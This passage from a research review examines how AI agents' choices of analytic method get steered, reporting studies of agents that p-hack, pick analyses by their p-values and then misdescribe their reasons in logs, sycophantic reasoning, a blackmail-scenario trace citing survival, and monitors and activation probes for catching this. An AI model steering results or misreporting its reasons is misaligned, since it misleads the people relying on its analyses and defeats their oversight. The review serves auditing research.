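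The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21% to 23% under the other three. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support but did not eliminate it. An auditor with a transcript can therefore detect some of the searching that a summary of the final analysis leaves out.

Stated belief had a clear effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment and a small one here. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

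- Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave it many results to choose from. Bertran and colleagues let each agent decide how many to fit, within a limit of 250 messages or an hour.
- The first experiment told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings mattered and reminded them of their perspective in every round. The enthusiastic persona in the second had to follow sound practice and be transparent about the strength of the evidence.
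- The first compared estimates and the second compared verdicts. As with the human teams, beliefs can shift an estimate without changing whether the analyst calls the hypothesis supported.

Bertran and colleagues also told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes choices such as whether to use a stock or a flow. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed the quantity in advance.

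Having many results to choose from is not enough to produce a gap either. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna went through the same ten rounds as Sonnet 4.6 and showed no gap. Most plausibly, a belief matters when an agent sees many results and must choose one, but only for some models. None of these experiments ran the same model through both designs, so they don't show how much the design contributes.

A third study supports the distinction between belief and instruction. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 Stanford report by Samuel Asher and colleagues, examined whether coding agents search through analyses for a favourable result, a practice known as p-hacking. Miao and colleagues summarise this study and that of Bertran and colleagues as finding that explicit prompting can get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or directional framing shifts them only modestly.

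### From estimates to a verdict

An agent can change its conclusion while its estimates stay much the same. Alizadeh and colleagues used a further prompt to tell Claude Code and Codex to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, within the range of uncertainty. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

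Analysts also need a method for turning a set of estimates into a verdict. Under one of Claude Code's neutral plans, the hypothesis would be supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Another analyst might count every negative estimate, whether significant or not. If all six estimates were negative but only two were significant, an analyst would reject the hypothesis under the first rule and find support for it under the second.

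The researchers attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to the lack of a decision rule in many of its plans. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated a rule in advance, but only 8 did under the new prompt. Of the 12 runs without a rule, at least 10 declared support.

Their own counts suggest that this is not the main explanation. In total, 18 runs declared support, so at least 6 of the 8 runs that stated a rule must be among them. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. Some of the later rules were easier to satisfy, and one run counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. Another run introduced its counting rule only after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates had the expected sign. A stated rule is therefore weak protection unless the auditor also checks when the agent wrote it, how strict it is and whether the agent followed it.

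### Picking by result without an assigned belief

An agent can choose a method because of the result it gives, even when it hasn't been assigned a belief. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They told the agent that the team needed one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study, and asked the agent to explain its choice.

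GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect on 97 of 99 datasets. The rates were 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the 18 measures were independent, an analyst who tested each once would find at least one significant result about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60). GPT-6-Luna must have searched more widely, for example by trying subgroups or different adjustments.

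The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran the agents' programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave a significant result between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test at the 5% level should. The false findings arose because the agents chose among valid tests after seeing the results.

To measure this dependence in real data, Gunsilius and colleagues returned to the immigration survey. They posed as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank and asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression for six welfare outcomes. All six estimates were negative, and the agent reported the one for support for the unemployed because it was the clearest.

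They then reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original, and on 32 of 500 where it did not. It picked the analysis about two and a half times as often when the p-value was that small.

The think tank's politics had no visible effect on the agent's choice of analysis. On the full data, the agent led with this analysis in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration think tank and in 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration one. A test that changed only the think tank's politics would have missed the influence of the results on that choice.

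The agent's log was an unreliable record of this influence. In it, the agent gave the clear negative estimate as the reason for its final choice, but it had earlier described the extra regressions as a check on breadth and denied that results were driving its decisions. The reruns settled whether results influenced the agent because they measured what it did when the results changed.

Habit also affects which method the agent chooses. In a second application, the agent analysed a well-known 1994 dataset on how a higher minimum wage affected employment in fast-food restaurants. It could count employees in several ways, such as total headcount or full-time equivalents without managers. Across thousands of reruns, the agent chose each of the main measures at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. But it used full-time equivalents without managers 39% of the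 time when another measure would have given a stronger result.

On the minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such dependence. In one run it declined to lead with the smallest p-value, because it had looked at about 30 results and picking the smallest would overstate the evidence. But it reported significant effects on 74% of the simulated datasets that contained no effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

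### Repeated runs and labelled data

Conclusions also vary between runs of the same prompt. Under Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted between 14 and 107 models per run, and Codex between 2 and 58. Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 10% of runs, and Codex in 15%. At those rates, two runs of the same agent would disagree about 18% of the time for Claude Code and 26% for Codex.

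This variation may be arbitrary, but a user can easily exploit it to get the conclusion they want. If 10% of Claude Code's runs support the hypothesis, someone who reruns it until one does would need ten attempts on average. Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and $1.68 per analysis, so ten attempts at that price would cost less than $20. The final transcript would not show this selection, because it happened between runs.

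The method can also change the data before the analysis starts. Researchers often use a language model to label texts and then test a hypothesis on the labels. Bertran and colleagues cite *Large Language Model Hacking* for the finding that the choice of labelling model and prompt can systematically bias the conclusions.

In an invented example, a researcher tests whether female politicians receive more hostile messages than male ones, using a model to label 1,000 messages to each group. If the prompt defines hostility as only threats and insults, the model labels 6% of the messages to women and 5% of those to men as hostile. The difference is about one standard error, so the researcher finds no clear evidence. If the definition also includes sneering, the figures are 20% and 15%, a difference of about three standard errors, and the researcher concludes that women receive more hostility. Both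 definitions are defensible, and the statistical test is the same. An auditor who checks only the analysis script would miss the choice that decided the result, because the script starts from the finished labels.

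## How often it happens in judgements, forecasts and ordinary questions

For judgements, forecasts and everyday questions, researchers have measured contradictory answers, shifts in approval rates and changes of ethical theory within a reasoning trace. These figures don't show how often, in ordinary use, an irrelevant detail leads a model to a different method and so to a different answer. Most of the models studied date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

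### Opposite questions without a hint

The question about the Ajay River came from a set of 4,834 pairs. Each pair asks about the same two things in both orders, for example whether one book is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Arcuschin and colleagues put no hint or opinion in the prompts, so only the order of the names differs. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

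- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

These criteria exclude small shifts and many differences due to chance. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the pairs still qualified on average.

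The table shows the models with enough unfaithful pairs to break down. The last column multiplies the first two percentages.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Of these, argument changed | Of these, facts changed | Argument changed, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 78% | 51% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 45% | 67% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 28% | 76% | 1.8% |
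| Qwen 32B | 4.5% | 19% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 76% | 36% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 41% | 88% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 8% | 14% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.2% | 22% | 68% | 0.3% |

Models that reason at length before answering had lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. A longer budget raised Claude's rate to 0.25%. With the short budget, Claude often declined to answer for lack of information, whereas in its longer reasoning it sometimes made up a reason to say Yes or No.

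Only a changed argument resembles a choice of method, since a changed fact is a wrong premise. In many pairs both the facts and the argument change, so the last column overstates how often only the argument changed. Across eight models, a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs had a changed argument and no changed facts.

Even the changed arguments vary in kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes argued that US postal codes rise from west to east, and sometimes from east to west, depending on the order of the two codes in the question. At most one of these rules can be right, so the model changed a factual claim rather than its method.

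A case about the city of Mérida comes closer to a choice between legitimate methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the longer thinking budget, said that Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad on 8 of 10 runs, but when the question was reversed it said that Pavlohrad was smaller on 9 of 10. It referred to the area of the "city proper" or the urban area on 7 of the first 10 runs, where that supported Mérida being smaller, and on 5 of the 10 runs with the question reversed. Published figures for Mérida's area include 27 and 59 square kilometres, and a geographer could defend more than one boundary.

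Few such cases remain in the data, because the researchers filtered out ambiguous questions. A manual check suggests that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. The filter suits their purpose because answering Yes twice can be correct if a question has two readings, but it also removes most method-sensitive questions. The rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% with weaker filters. Their fall under the stronger filter doesn't show how much steering it removed, because some of the discarded contradictions were probably legitimate.

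### Searching for influences nobody suspected

To test for steering, an auditor needs a detail to vary, and may not think of the one that matters. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe a system that proposes the details itself. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might affect the outcome, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the writing.
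2. For each feature, it edits applications into two versions, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it. A second check rejects features whose edits change other things too.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the system compares how many decisions flip in each direction.
4. The system drops any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases. The rest are unmentioned influences if the difference is statistically significant.

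The significance threshold becomes stricter as the number of features grows, which limits the false alarms an auditor would otherwise get from testing many of them. With 20 features, for instance, each needs a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. As a check, the researchers planted secret preferences in a model, and the system found 85% of them.

They ran it on seven models and three tasks: choosing candidates for interview, approving loans and admitting students. The unmentioned influences moved acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Most concerned gender or ethnicity and favoured women and minority applicants, as the résumé experiment with names also suggested. More surprisingly, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it, and two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

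Reasoning training did not make the influences more visible. On loans, QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned influences as a related model without that training.

One loan application shows something close to a choice of method. Its two versions differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer could defend either way of weighing the ratio, and neither trace mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between versions.

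A shift of 3.7 points is a net change of about 90 applications. It could come from 90 flips in one direction and none in the other, or from 200 and 110, so it can hide opposite effects on different applicants. Because the model answered each version only once, the total number of flips also includes some that would have happened by chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues also did not label the methods in the traces. The results show that irrelevant details change decisions without appearing as reasons, but they do not show how often this happens because the details change how the model weighs the evidence.

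### Ethical frameworks within a trace

People can answer moral questions by several well-known, accepted methods, which can lead to different verdicts. Someone who asks whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to prevent harm can start from the duty of confidentiality, the likely consequences or what a doctor of good character would do.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, measured how often models move between moral frameworks. They gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 moral scenarios and asked for four reasoning steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five frameworks: duty, consequences, character and two kinds of social agreement. The framework with the most points counted as dominant.

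The dominant framework changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Only 16% to 18% of traces kept the same framework throughout. If the models had picked one of the five frameworks at random at each step, the framework would have changed 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of traces would have kept the same one. The models therefore switched frameworks often, but less often than chance would predict.

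Many of these changes may be slight. The top framework typically received about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis can put another ahead. The format also encouraged changes, because the third step required the models to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives. All three models leaned towards consequences at that step.

The traces seldom explain the changes. Huang and colleagues scored each trace from 0 to 1 for how well it justified its changes, and gave traces with no changes a 1. Llama averaged 0.191, but 17.7% of its traces had no changes, so the rest must have averaged about (0.191 − 0.177) / 0.823, or 0.02. Human annotators, however, judged 94% of the changes they saw to be logically justified. This may be because a change of framework can seem reasonable to a reader even when the trace gives no reason for it.

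It is less clear whether the framework predicts the verdict, because the researchers mainly report accuracy against the benchmarks' labels. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models answered 100 scenarios, either freely or under each of the five frameworks in turn. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy was 60.8% when the models chose freely and averaged 53.4% when they had to use one framework. A drop that large means that at least 7% of the verdicts changed. The true share could be much higher, since changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong. Comparing the five verdicts on each scenario with one another, instead of with the label, would show how often the framework changes the verdict.

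In a small test of persuasion, researchers challenged models' verdicts with an argument about consequences. The models changed or modified their position on 16 of 20 traces that had moved between frameworks, and on 8 of 20 that had kept to one. This suggests that an argument from one framework can change a verdict, especially when the original reasoning had not kept to a single framework.

### Arguments that lean towards a favoured answer

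A model can also slant its reasoning without changing frameworks, by choosing which considerations to discuss. Researchers have studied this mostly as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded six models' answers to neutral prompts. They then added a remark, attributed to either the user or a Stanford professor, that favoured a different answer, and counted how often the model adopted that answer. About half of the roughly 6,000 questions had a correct answer, and the rest were moral dilemmas, requests for feedback and questions about social attitudes.

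The models adopted suggested answers more often on questions without a correct answer. Among the cases the researchers classified, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote out its reasoning and still adopted the professor's suggestion on 71% of subjective questions and 8% of objective ones. When the suggestion came from the user, it adopted it on 13% of subjective questions. Giving some weight to a professor's view is defensible, so not all of the 71% is sycophancy. Many of the subjective questions also offer only two options, so any change of answer counts as agreement, even if it was an accident of wording.

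Written reasoning usually reduced sycophancy, but not always. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one on 17% of questions when it reasoned step by step, and on 8% when it answered directly.

Feng and colleagues examined how the sycophantic traces of three small open models justified the favoured answers, and sorted the traces by type of flaw. On objective questions, the most common flaw was a conclusion that did not follow from the reasoning, which a careful reader can notice. On subjective questions, it was one-sidedness. In one example, a horror writer feels guilty about enjoying the torture scenes he writes, and the user thinks he should stop. Qwen2.5 discusses his mental health, the harm to readers and his professional responsibility, and concludes that he should stop. It mentions that the scenes are crucial to the story but makes no case for continuing.

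Each of those considerations is legitimate, so a reader can't identify the slant by checking them one at a time. It is hard to tell how much of the slant the user caused, because the researchers looked for one-sidedness only in traces that ended in the suggested answer, and they told the model labelling the traces to find the flaw that justified the "biased choice". Traces written without any suggestion could be just as one-sided. A fair comparison would mix the two groups and hide from the labeller which answer the prompt had favoured.

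A model may also lean towards its own first answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this using the probabilities that small models gave each option before reasoning. When Mistral-7B was more confident at the start, it wrote shorter explanations, gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often reached the answer it already favoured.

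This could partly reflect the questions, since easy questions make a model confident and need little argument. Wan and colleagues found some support for their own explanation when they supplied the relevant facts, which leaves less room for selective recall. The benefit of reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo 2. These results are correlations, and they don't show how often a first impression decides the method.

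### Forecasts from different base rates

The reference class matters most directly in forecasting, because a forecaster often starts from how frequently similar events have happened. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether telling models to start this way makes them more accurate. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, using a plain prompt and 37 variations of it.

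The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
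| Plain | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason in frequencies | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Several reference classes | 44.3% | 13.9 points | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

None of the three improvements was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The Bayesian prompt, which made the forecasts more extreme, significantly reduced accuracy.

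Two forecasters can be equally accurate and still give a manager opposite advice. In the project example, suppose that 45% of projects like the manager's finish on time. A forecaster who always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.45 × 0.7² + 0.55 × 0.3² = 0.27. One who always says 60% has the same expected score, 0.45 × 0.4² + 0.55 × 0.6² = 0.27.

The average forecast can also change little when individual forecasts change a lot. Starting from the base rate lowered the average by 2.5 points, which would also happen if half the forecasts rose by 20 points and the other half fell by 25.

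Schoenegger and colleagues also did not name a reference class in the base-rate prompt. They asked for the historical frequency of "similar events" and left the model to decide which events were similar. They therefore tested whether looking for a base rate helps, not whether the choice of base rate changes the forecast. To test that, a researcher could ask a model the same question several times, naming a different reference class each time, and record how far apart the forecasts are and whether they fall on both sides of a decision threshold.

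### What a real rate would measure

A rate for ordinary use has two factors:

rate = (share of questions that are method-sensitive) × (share of those on which an irrelevant detail changes both the method and the answer)

As an invented example, suppose a researcher draws 1,000 questions at random from real use, and legitimate methods give different answers to 200 of them. On 20 of those 200, a remark about what the user hopes to hear makes the model switch methods and give a different answer. The remark therefore changes the method and the answer on 20% × 10% = 2% of all questions, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

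The questions have to come from real use because researchers usually choose theirs for another purpose. The data analysis experiments used questions on which people had already disagreed, which raises the first factor. Filtering out ambiguous questions brings it close to zero.

For the second factor, the researcher would run the paired-prompt test on each method-sensitive question and count only the part of the remark's effect that comes from changing the method. Running each of the 200 questions 100 times in each of three versions (with the remark, with no remark and with a neutral remark) would require 60,000 traces.

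It also matters whether the rate counts questions or answers. If the remark changes 2% of the answers to the 1,000 questions, it could be changing every answer on 20 questions or one answer in ten on each of 200. The share of questions affected is 2% in the first case and 20% in the second. The first pattern would be easy to find by testing individual questions, but the second would look like noise on most of them.

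The result applies only to prompts that contain such a remark. If 30% of real prompts do, and the questions are otherwise similar, the 2% rate becomes 0.6% across all prompts.

The first factor is easier to measure because it requires no traces, only a list of legitimate methods for each question and the answers they give. It also limits how often an unstated influence can decide an answer through the choice between legitimate methods. If 5% of a firm's questions are method-sensitive, that limit is 5% of its questions, whichever model the firm uses.

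## Reading a single trace for signs of a steered choice

An auditor often has only one trace and no budget for hundreds of reruns. Checking that trace step by step only catches steps that don't follow from earlier ones, so it misses a steered choice of method when the method is well executed.

### What a step checker accepts

In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical solutions in this way. Given a solution divided into numbered steps, it returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The checker is good at finding right answers that rest on bad reasoning. In a collection of 674,000 solutions with correct final answers, it flagged 53,700. Human experts confirmed 88% of a sample of 50 flags, which suggests that at least 7% of the collection contains a faulty step.

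The grading instructions allow different methods. A solution that tries several approaches passes if its conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound. If the problem is ambiguous, the checker considers every interpretation and accepts a solution that fits any of them. The instructions also warn against marking a solution wrong because it differs from the reference solution, since another method may be "equally valid".

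In mathematics these rules do little harm, because valid proofs can't contradict each other. But applied to the manager's question, they would accept both the trace that recommends approval based on the team's record and the one that recommends rejection based on the firm's record.

The instructions require a solid logical basis for every step, but that requirement would not show which trace was steered. A strict checker might object that "let me look at how this team has done" has no such basis, and the same objection applies to a line about looking at the firm's record.

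Miao and colleagues point out that reviews of research have the same limit, which helps explain how analyses with opposite conclusions could pass both AI and expert review.

Wu and colleagues' checker also doesn't receive the full trace. Another model first rewrites the trace as a short solution, keeping the steps that contribute to the answer and leaving out trial and error, repeated calculations and abandoned assumptions. The short version takes less work to check, and a failed attempt doesn't count against a later proof. But if a model had calculated 30% from the firm's record before using the team's, the rewritten version could omit the 30%, so an auditor looking for a steered choice needs the original trace.

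### A checklist for the reader

The auditor can look at how the model came to use its method instead of checking whether the steps are correct. The checklist below is a proposal, not an established test. It works best alongside a list of the legitimate methods, so the auditor knows which ones the trace might have left out.

1. The trace mentions no other legitimate method. The reader then can't tell that the answer depended on a choice, and the model may never have weighed the alternatives. In the project example, the firm's 30% would be missing.
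2. The trace gives no reason that favours the method over its rivals. Something other than the written reasoning may then have settled the choice, such as chance, habit or an unstated influence.
3. A rough result appears before the model settles on a method. If "12 out of 20 is more than half" comes before any argument for the team's record, the model already had the answer that record would give and could have chosen it for that reason.
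4. The model drops a method once it has the result. Suppose it calculates 30% from the firm's record and only then objects that the firm's projects are too varied. Nothing about the figure of 30% supports that objection, so the model could have raised it earlier. Sometimes a result does expose a real fault, such as a success rate above 100%.
5. The model holds favoured and unfavoured results to different standards. It might reject the firm's record because some of the projects are old, without checking how old the team's projects are. The auditor can test for this by applying each objection to the method the model kept.

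The absence of an alternative method or a reason for the choice in a trace is weak evidence of steering, because models often leave both out. In the study of moral frameworks, for instance, Llama's traces almost never included a reason for changing frameworks.

The choice may also be arbitrary. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI scientist systems, which use language models to carry out a research project from first idea to finished paper. One of them, Agent Laboratory, had to choose four of 20 datasets to test its method on. The researchers shuffled the list before every run, yet in 82% of the runs where the system made a choice, it took the first four datasets listed. This is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't favour any particular result, because the list was shuffled.

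The other system, The AI Scientist v2, chose easy datasets 18% of the time when the prompt left out the best previous score on each dataset. When the prompt included the scores, which were highest on the easy datasets, the share rose to 47%. This looks much more like steering, but a reader can see it only by comparing the choices made under both versions of the prompt.

If the auditor can run a neutral version of the prompt, they can measure how often each sign appears without the suspected influence. Suppose 80% of unsteered traces and 90% of steered ones give no reason for the method. Finding no reason then multiplies the odds that the trace was steered by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. A sign that appears in 5% of unsteered traces and 30% of steered ones would multiply the odds by six.

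A trace with none of these signs doesn't prove that the choice was unsteered either, since the model may have estimated each method's result without writing it down.

### One estimate held to two standards

The two agents in Miao and colleagues' immigration study illustrate the last item on the checklist. Both found nearly the same negative association in the pooled data.

The anti-immigration agent noted that the estimates were consistently negative and summarised them as showing that immigration reduces support for welfare. For healthcare, it reported that support fell by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the immigrant share, or by 0.07 points after adjusting for individual characteristics. The pro-immigration agent described its estimates as small and mostly not significant. It wrote that the pooled approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned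 to compare each country with itself over time.

This objection applied to both agents' estimates, but only the agent with an unwelcome result raised it. The anti-immigration agent also had reason for caution in its own figures, since a single adjustment had removed about two thirds of the effect.

A double standard would be harder for an auditor to detect with only one of these traces. In its trace, the pro-immigration agent moves away from an unwelcome result for a sound reason, as a careful analyst with no stake in the question might. The auditor would also have to see how the agent treated a welcome result. If it later accepted a positive estimate from pooled data without mentioning differences between countries, that trace alone would contain the inconsistency.

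The anti-immigration agent's trace is even harder to read, because the clue is an objection that the agent didn't make. A reader will notice that it's missing only if they know what a sceptical analyst would have asked. They can work this out by imagining that the estimate had the opposite sign and listing the objections that someone with the agent's belief would then raise.

### How well similar rules work

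Luo and colleagues came closest to testing such a checklist. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules for detecting four problems in AI-run research. Several of the rules resemble checklist items, such as whether the system ignored harder datasets without justification, justified its choice of metric, or reported only the most favourable of several runs.

For each problem, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The model judged each project twice, first from the finished paper alone and then from the paper with its logs and code. The table leaves out the fourth problem, leaks of test data into training, because it is an error, not a choice of method. The last two columns refer to judgements made with the logs and code.

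| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Share of real cases caught | Share of sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting of results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the finished papers were almost useless for this purpose. The logs helped a good deal because they recorded what the system had tried and left out.

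The false alarms would matter more in practice, where steered choices may be much rarer than one in two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are steered, and the rules for selective reporting work equally well here. They would flag 67 of the steered traces and 243 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flags would be correct. The rules could help an auditor decide which traces to examine further, but a flag alone would not establish that a choice was steered.

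The accuracy figures may not carry over to real cases. Some problems, including misused metrics, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand, and inserted problems may be easier to spot than natural ones. On the other hand, the published prompt for selective reporting ends with a question about data leakage, apparently a copying mistake. If the researchers used that wording, it may have lowered the score.

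Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read full transcripts of data analyses, recorded the problems it found and gave a verdict on each run. Searching through specifications, overstating conclusions and estimating the wrong quantity were all much more common in the runs it rejected. Since the same auditor did both tasks, this shows that its judgements were consistent, but they could still be wrong. The auditor also did not reliably notice an elementary mistake, found in under 1% of runs, in which the analyst's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate. The researchers corrected those cases with a simple program.

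### What people infer from a trace

Several items on the checklist only require the auditor to notice what is in the trace. Working out which part of the text caused a later part is much harder. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well 80 people with university degrees could do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces from two reasoning models that had solved simple arithmetic problems.

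In each of the 50 questions, participants saw a trace with a target sentence and four earlier sentences marked. Deleting one of the four made the model write something different in place of the target sentence, while deleting any of the others did not. Participants also saw the replacement sentence and had to say which deletion had produced it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

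The test is stricter than an auditor's task. In Levy and colleagues' example, the model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without an earlier line about breaking the problem down, it instead began a sentence about what to find first. Both versions could lead to the same calculation, so the low scores don't show that people would fail to recognise a method or notice a missing alternative. They do suggest that readers shouldn't assume a reason caused a choice just because it comes right before it.

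In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, some traces contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive. The researchers resampled the traces until no line with that meaning appeared anywhere in the remaining text. The model's decisions hardly changed, whereas removing lines that set out a plan had a larger effect. In the project example, "this team's record is more relevant" could likewise have made no difference. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough to establish what caused a model's answer.

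### Monitors and hinted traces

Language models have also struggled to spot reasoning that a hint has influenced. In informal tests, some of the researchers who ran the transplant experiments showed other models reasoning in which the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had adopted a wrong answer from a hint, and asked them to find the flaw. Weaker models consistently found none. Frontier models in 2025 often agreed with the reasoning too, even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own.

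A much simpler tool did somewhat better at a different task, telling hinted traces from unhinted ones. The researchers trained a classifier that counts individual words, and it was right 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the set-up. Besides "wait", words such as "alternatively" and "maybe" were rarer in hinted traces. The classifier doesn't identify a flaw, and it can learn the difference only from examples of both kinds of trace. A trace could also be unusually confident because the question was easy.

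All the hinted traces in the flaw-finding tests ended in a wrong answer, so each had to contain a mistake or a bad judgement. A trace with a steered choice between legitimate methods may contain neither, so the steering should be harder to detect. The wording of the monitor's task may also matter, because a monitor given a list of legitimate methods can report which ones the model considered in the trace, even if it finds no flaw.

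A stronger monitor may help. Howe and Carroll found that one-sided reasoning could lead a small monitor to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged, but rarely had this effect on a stronger one.

### Reading activations instead of text

A model's activations might reveal an influence that its text doesn't. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes read the residual stream just before the first word of reasoning and just after the last. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of the network updates and passes to the next.

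The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, or a label in the question's metadata. When a model gave the hinted answer, the researchers labelled the case as motivated if the model had chosen a different option without the hint, and as aligned if it had chosen the same one. The probe had to tell motivated cases from aligned ones. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers excluded traces that contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

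A text monitor, GPT-5-nano, served as a comparison for the probes. It was given the prompt, the whole trace and a description of the hint. The probe that used activations from before any reasoning did about as well as the monitor. The probe that used activations from after the reasoning did better than the monitor, though by less for Llama.

A further test used the probe to predict, before the reasoning began, whether a model would switch to the hinted answer, this time including cases where it resisted the hint. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82 (0.5 is chance), so the probe would still produce many false alarms.

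The probes may not detect motivated reasoning itself. On an easy question, the activations may already contain the model's own answer before it starts to write, so a probe could separate motivated from aligned cases by detecting whether that answer matches the hint. Such a probe would still be useful for multiple-choice questions, but it would not work on a question where the model has no answer until it picks a method.

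The comparison with the monitor also has limits. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. The researchers also helped both methods by training the probe on examples with hints and telling the monitor what the hint was. An auditor who doesn't know which influence to look for couldn't do either.

Mirtaheri and Belkin say that their results still need testing beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints. Applying their approach to the choice of method is difficult because the traces are hard to label. They ran each model so that it always chose the most likely next word, which gave one answer per prompt and made a switch easy to identify. Models usually run with some randomness, and may use different methods on different runs. We then can't tell which individual traces the influence changed, as in the example of the keen manager, so we can't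 train a probe to recognise them.

One way around this is to label prompts instead of traces. A researcher could measure how much an irrelevant remark changes the share of traces that use each method, across many questions, and train a probe to predict that change before the model starts writing. The probe would show which questions are at risk, but not whether a particular trace was steered. It would also require the model's activations, which companies rarely provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

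## Comparing an answer with other methods and fixing the method in advance

Probes and paired prompts work best when the auditor already suspects a particular influence. The auditor can also check an answer without suspecting any particular influence, by running many legitimate analyses of the same question and seeing where the reported answer falls among the results.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the m-value. Let T be the result of an analysis path drawn at random from the legitimate ones, and t₀ the reported result. Then:

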